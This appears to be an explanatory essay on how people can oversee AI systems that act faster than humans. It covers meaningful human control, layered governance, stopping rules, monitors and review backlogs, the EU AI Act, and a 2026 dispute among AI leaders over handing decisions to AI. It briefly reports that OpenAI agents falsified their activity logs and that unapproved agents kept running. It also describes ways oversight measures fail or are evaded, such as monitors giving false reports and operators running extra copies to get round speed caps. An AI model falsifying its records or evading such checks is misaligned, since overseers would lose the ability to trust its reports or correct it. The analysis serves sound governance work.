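A person working on an unsolved problem is too late once someone else's proof appears, and has little hope now of being first if AI can solve it. Mathematicians keep some authority because others rely on them to decide which results are important and what formal statements mean, but they have less leverage than that might suggest. After the open letter, OpenAI helped assemble an advisory group of nine mathematicians. The group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models. OpenAI published its 700 papers soon afterwards, though it promised to pay for conferences to help people understand them.

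### Why speed is hard to isolate

A new AI model is often faster, more capable and cheaper to run in large numbers than the one before it. If people supervise it less closely, comparing their behaviour before and after can't show which of these changes was responsible. The people supervising also change. The experienced users in Anthropic's data may have chosen different tasks from the beginners, and Claude Code's number of users doubled in roughly the last six weeks of the study.

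Reilly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 earned almost the same score in *LabBench*, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. Models can therefore differ sevenfold in speed while making decisions of almost the same quality. A scientist reviewing the two agents' proposals would have the same mistakes to catch, but Astra could give her seven times as many proposals in a day.

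An experiment with a single model would be better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would suit it because it comes in standard and Ultrafast versions. An employer could assign the two versions to developers at random, give everyone one agent and the same tasks, and plant the same errors in the agents' work. If developers with the fast version caught fewer errors, speed would be the likely cause. A third group with several standard agents each would show how much the volume of work alone makes developers miss errors.

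## How slow people govern fast processes

If developers catch fewer errors when an agent works faster, they could slow the agent down or stop relying on people to follow every step. Drivers can't follow the process that triggers an airbag, but people still control airbags well because engineers decided years earlier when they should fire. The main reply to the argument from speed is that people can govern AI systems in a similar way, even if they can't follow them moment by moment.

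### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed account of what it was. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that being present isn't enough, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

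They build on a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding on it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would act differently.
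- Tracing: at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

Tracking failed in an image-recognition program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was only detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. The mutual fund's selling program in the Flash Crash had a similar flaw, because it tracked trading volume instead of the supply of willing buyers. The fund's staff could have found this flaw before the sale by testing the program on a simulated day with heavy trading and few buyers.

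Neither condition requires anyone to act while the system is running. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Pilots normally let a collision-avoidance system take over in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked beforehand how that system behaves, but didn't, may likewise be responsible for a collision he had no time to prevent.

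Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave commanders to decide where it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control. Ordering commanders to understand the weapon may not help. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed six matters that a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether the enemy could take over its software.

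The conditions also allow outcomes that most people would hate. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack meets both. Tracing requires only one responsible person, so a few executives who set the goals of very fast AI systems could satisfy it while everyone else only watched.

The account is less detailed about what happens when people change their minds. A system that tracks human reasons should respond to new ones, but it can do so only as fast as people form and express them. If managers revise an agent's instructions once a month, a system at k = 1,000 works for about 83 subjective years under each version. That is harmless for a stable instruction such as "don't hit pedestrians", but riskier when the system's own work keeps creating situations that nobody has formed a view about.

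### Layers that change at different speeds

Societies already govern fast processes through slower ones. Sandberg describes layers that change at different speeds, with slow-changing constitutions underlying laws, policies, social norms and fashions. In food safety, for example, a legislature might revise the law every ten years and an agency its detailed rules every year. An inspector visits each restaurant every few months, a cook checks the refrigerator daily, and its thermostat may adjust the cooling every minute. The thermostat acts about five million times as often as the legislature, but people don't worry that the legislature has lost control of food safety.

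To govern a thermostat, legislators need their rules to reach it through the layers in between, and they need to hear about it when people fall ill. They don't need to watch it themselves. Sandberg warns that there is no meaningful control once there is a break between the layers. He suggests that this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial instruments that banks were trading. The regulators had years to act, so the problem was that the instruments had changed in kind. A fast AI system could cause the same problem sooner because, unlike a thermostat, it could invent new things, and it could invent more of them between inspections.

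An obvious way to prevent such a break is to give a faster layer more power. Sandberg gives the example of an empire that loses a province because rebels can dig in before troops arrive from the capital. The emperor can let a local governor respond at once, but then has to worry about the governor's loyalty. If officials in the provinces begin to think faster but messages travel no faster, the emperor has to delegate more and the governors can rebel sooner.

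Governments can also speed up some of their own work. Sandberg expects this to work best for routine decisions with clear rules. He sees a danger that officials will come to favour whatever a computer can process over slow, messy questions that need judgement. The public may also find the resulting decisions opaque and not accept them as legitimate.

### What each instrument needs

People who can't follow a system in real time have several ways to govern it, and each works only under certain conditions.

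| Instrument | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and limits set beforehand | A good idea of the situations the system will meet | Circumstances change and the instructions don't |
| Automatic stopping rules | A measurable sign of danger | The danger takes a form nobody described |
| Reversible actions | A safe earlier state to return to | Other people have already acted on the result |
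| Delays at consequential steps | A way to recognise those steps | Harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful one |
| Caps on operating speed | A way to measure speed, and rivals who accept the cap | Operators run more copies instead |
| Fast automated monitors | Good reasons to trust the monitor | The monitor misses things or gives false reports |

Limits set beforehand can outlive the reasons for them. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, an AI agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and may carry on after the person who gave it the instruction has changed jobs. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though they treat the figure as rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. They propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for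 that purpose, and an expiry date. For a fast agent, expiry should probably depend on how much the agent has done, since thirty days at k = 50 is about four years of thinking.

Stopping rules share a problem with market circuit breakers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an emergency stop works only if somebody can foresee and specify the events that should trigger it, and people often can't do that for an agent in novel situations. A company could instead let the agent do only what is on a list and make it stop before anything else, so that nobody has to foresee every danger. But the agent will then stop before many harmless actions, and people who face constant requests for approval soon grant them without much thought.

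Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that undoing an agent's work requires a clearly defined safe state to go back to. Software developers usually have one because they keep old versions of their files, but a company that has emailed the wrong document to 10,000 customers doesn't. Even when reversal is possible in principle, speed makes it harder, because a fast system can do much more work that relies on a mistake before anyone notices it.

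A company can make an agent wait for a person's review before it takes any action that can't be undone. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight reviews, which would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each. If the agent worked ten times as fast, the reviews would take over 13 hours a day, so the company would need a second reviewer. Many businesses could afford that, provided that the agent or its software can identify which actions are irreversible.

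A delay helps only if something useful happens during it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention quarantine, originally a forty-day wait outside a harbour for ships that might be carrying disease. The wait was useful because infected sailors would fall ill in the meantime. Making an AI system wait an hour achieves nothing if nobody examines its plan and no new evidence arrives.

Sandberg thinks governments are unlikely to control the growth of computing in general but can require speed limits in particular places, as they do when they impose delays on stock exchanges. A cap on how fast an AI system may run would give its supervisor more time for each decision, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of decisions, since operators could run more copies. An inspector would also have trouble enforcing the cap, because a system's speed factor depends heavily on what the timing includes.

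Limits on what a system can do in an hour are easier to check than limits on how fast it thinks. A bank can refuse to send more than $10,000 an hour from an account without knowing anything about the system that controls it. Such a limit also lets the system think quickly where that is useful, whereas a general cap on thinking speed would be harmful in a system that prevents collisions.

Fast automated monitors can check every action and block dangerous ones immediately, while people read reports later. This solves the problem of response time, but people then have to decide whether to trust the monitor. Employers have the same difficulty with anyone who acts for them, because that person may know more than they do or want something different. People can take their time over this decision, though, and could spend months testing a monitor on known dangerous actions before relying on it.

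Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an agent should never write the record of its own actions, because OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs in the July 2026 incident. They accept that every checker needs another checker, without end.

### While there is still time to say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time. They want AI companies, and everyone who funds, regulates or uses their systems, to answer three questions in public. First, who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Second, who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? Third, what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

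They think the third question matters most, because authority is useless once a decision can no longer change the outcome. They propose that each laboratory publish how long every new generation of its systems took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a generation takes four months to build and six to review. With one review team, the review of the first generation ends six months after that generation is ready. The review of the sixth ends 16 months after it is ready, by which time the laboratory has finished the tenth.

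A second review team would stop this backlog from growing. But each new generation would still be ready two months before the review of the previous one ended, because extra reviewers don't necessarily make a single review shorter. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when reviewing takes longer than building, but they don't claim that control ends there. They want each laboratory to state beforehand which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

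They also want a supervisor who could halt the start of a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of agents outside a closed test environment. People make all three decisions at human speed, before the fast process begins. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. A bank supervisor also has funding that the bank can't withdraw, and powers that range from asking questions to giving orders.

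People who have the power to stop something may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it had not used the strongest by the time the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

*Who Can Say No?* seems to conflict with the tracking and tracing account over whether people can control a system that acts too fast for them to intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that letting a system run faster than people can respond gives control away. They would treat it as an irreversible decision that needs two people's agreement, if it happens at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can keep control of a system without being able to intervene while it acts. Airbags support their view, since they deploy in milliseconds and do almost exactly what their designers intended. An agent with a broad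 goal and internet access is closer to the case that worries Rosenbacke and colleagues, because nobody can list in advance what it might do. How much control people keep therefore depends less on a system's speed than on how well they can predict its behaviour.

The evidence for these proposals is mostly historical. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, including juries, vetoes and product recalls, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They chose the examples themselves, and they concede that every one was designed for something slower than frontier AI. They also disclose that three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions.

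### Rivals who don't slow down

Oversight takes time and money. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that the agent works without people. A company that adds reviews and delays may lose business to one that doesn't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Large financial commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

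Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with the measures that least disadvantage the first company to adopt them. A laboratory can publish the names of the people who can stop a project, and how long it spends building and reviewing, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. Binding pauses would come later, through a contract that, like many treaties, took effect only once enough laboratories had signed it. Investors, insurers and customers could refuse to deal with laboratories that stayed out. Even so, a laboratory facing an expensive pause could leave the agreement or move its work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting control will need legislation.

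Competition weakens some controls more than others. A cap on thinking speed slows everything a company's systems do, while holding back eight actions in a thousand slows them very little. Hospitals and banks have to defend their decisions to patients or regulators, so they may even prefer a supplier that can show who checked its system, though this helps the supplier only if customers ask for that information.

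### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

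These obligations don't apply yet. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues call some of the article's assumptions naive, such as that people can make sense of an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. A stop button works on a system at k = 1,000 only if somebody knows when to press it. The article sets no speed limit or minimum review time. Its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator might accept preset limits and automated monitors as part of effective oversight.

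Under the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if serious risks appear. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty for the organisation to implement all the oversight measures that the provider specified. Many agents may fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts. The code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk, but doesn't discuss emergency stops.

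### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand important decisions to AI at all. The argument peaked when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, where more people would die if humans kept driving after the machine was clearly safer.

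Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept one. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

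Amodei replied on 25 November in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that turning government over to AI was a terrible idea. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions, he wrote. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to rule by AI.

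In his post, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that automating whole tasks could save many lives, but that society might need to slow it down where it destroyed jobs too quickly or where people couldn't trust the AI's work. He added that other companies sell similar products, and accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different.

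*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) says that Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times wrote that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, but he did answer the one about autonomous weapons, by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its current models control such weapons. He didn't explain the remark about safety-critical cases, though it fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. Castro suggests that the leaders disagree less than their language implies, since Altman and Amodei both say that people should stay in control.

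Amodei's distinction is clear in simple cases, but many separate tasks can add up to something like government. A finance ministry might let AI forecast revenue, draft the budget and answer legislators' questions about it. The legislature would still vote, but it might no longer understand the choices or have much power over the people and systems that prepared them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

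Amodei set his firmest limit on using AI to build new AI systems. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". Amodei did not say how much supervision would be enough. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code.
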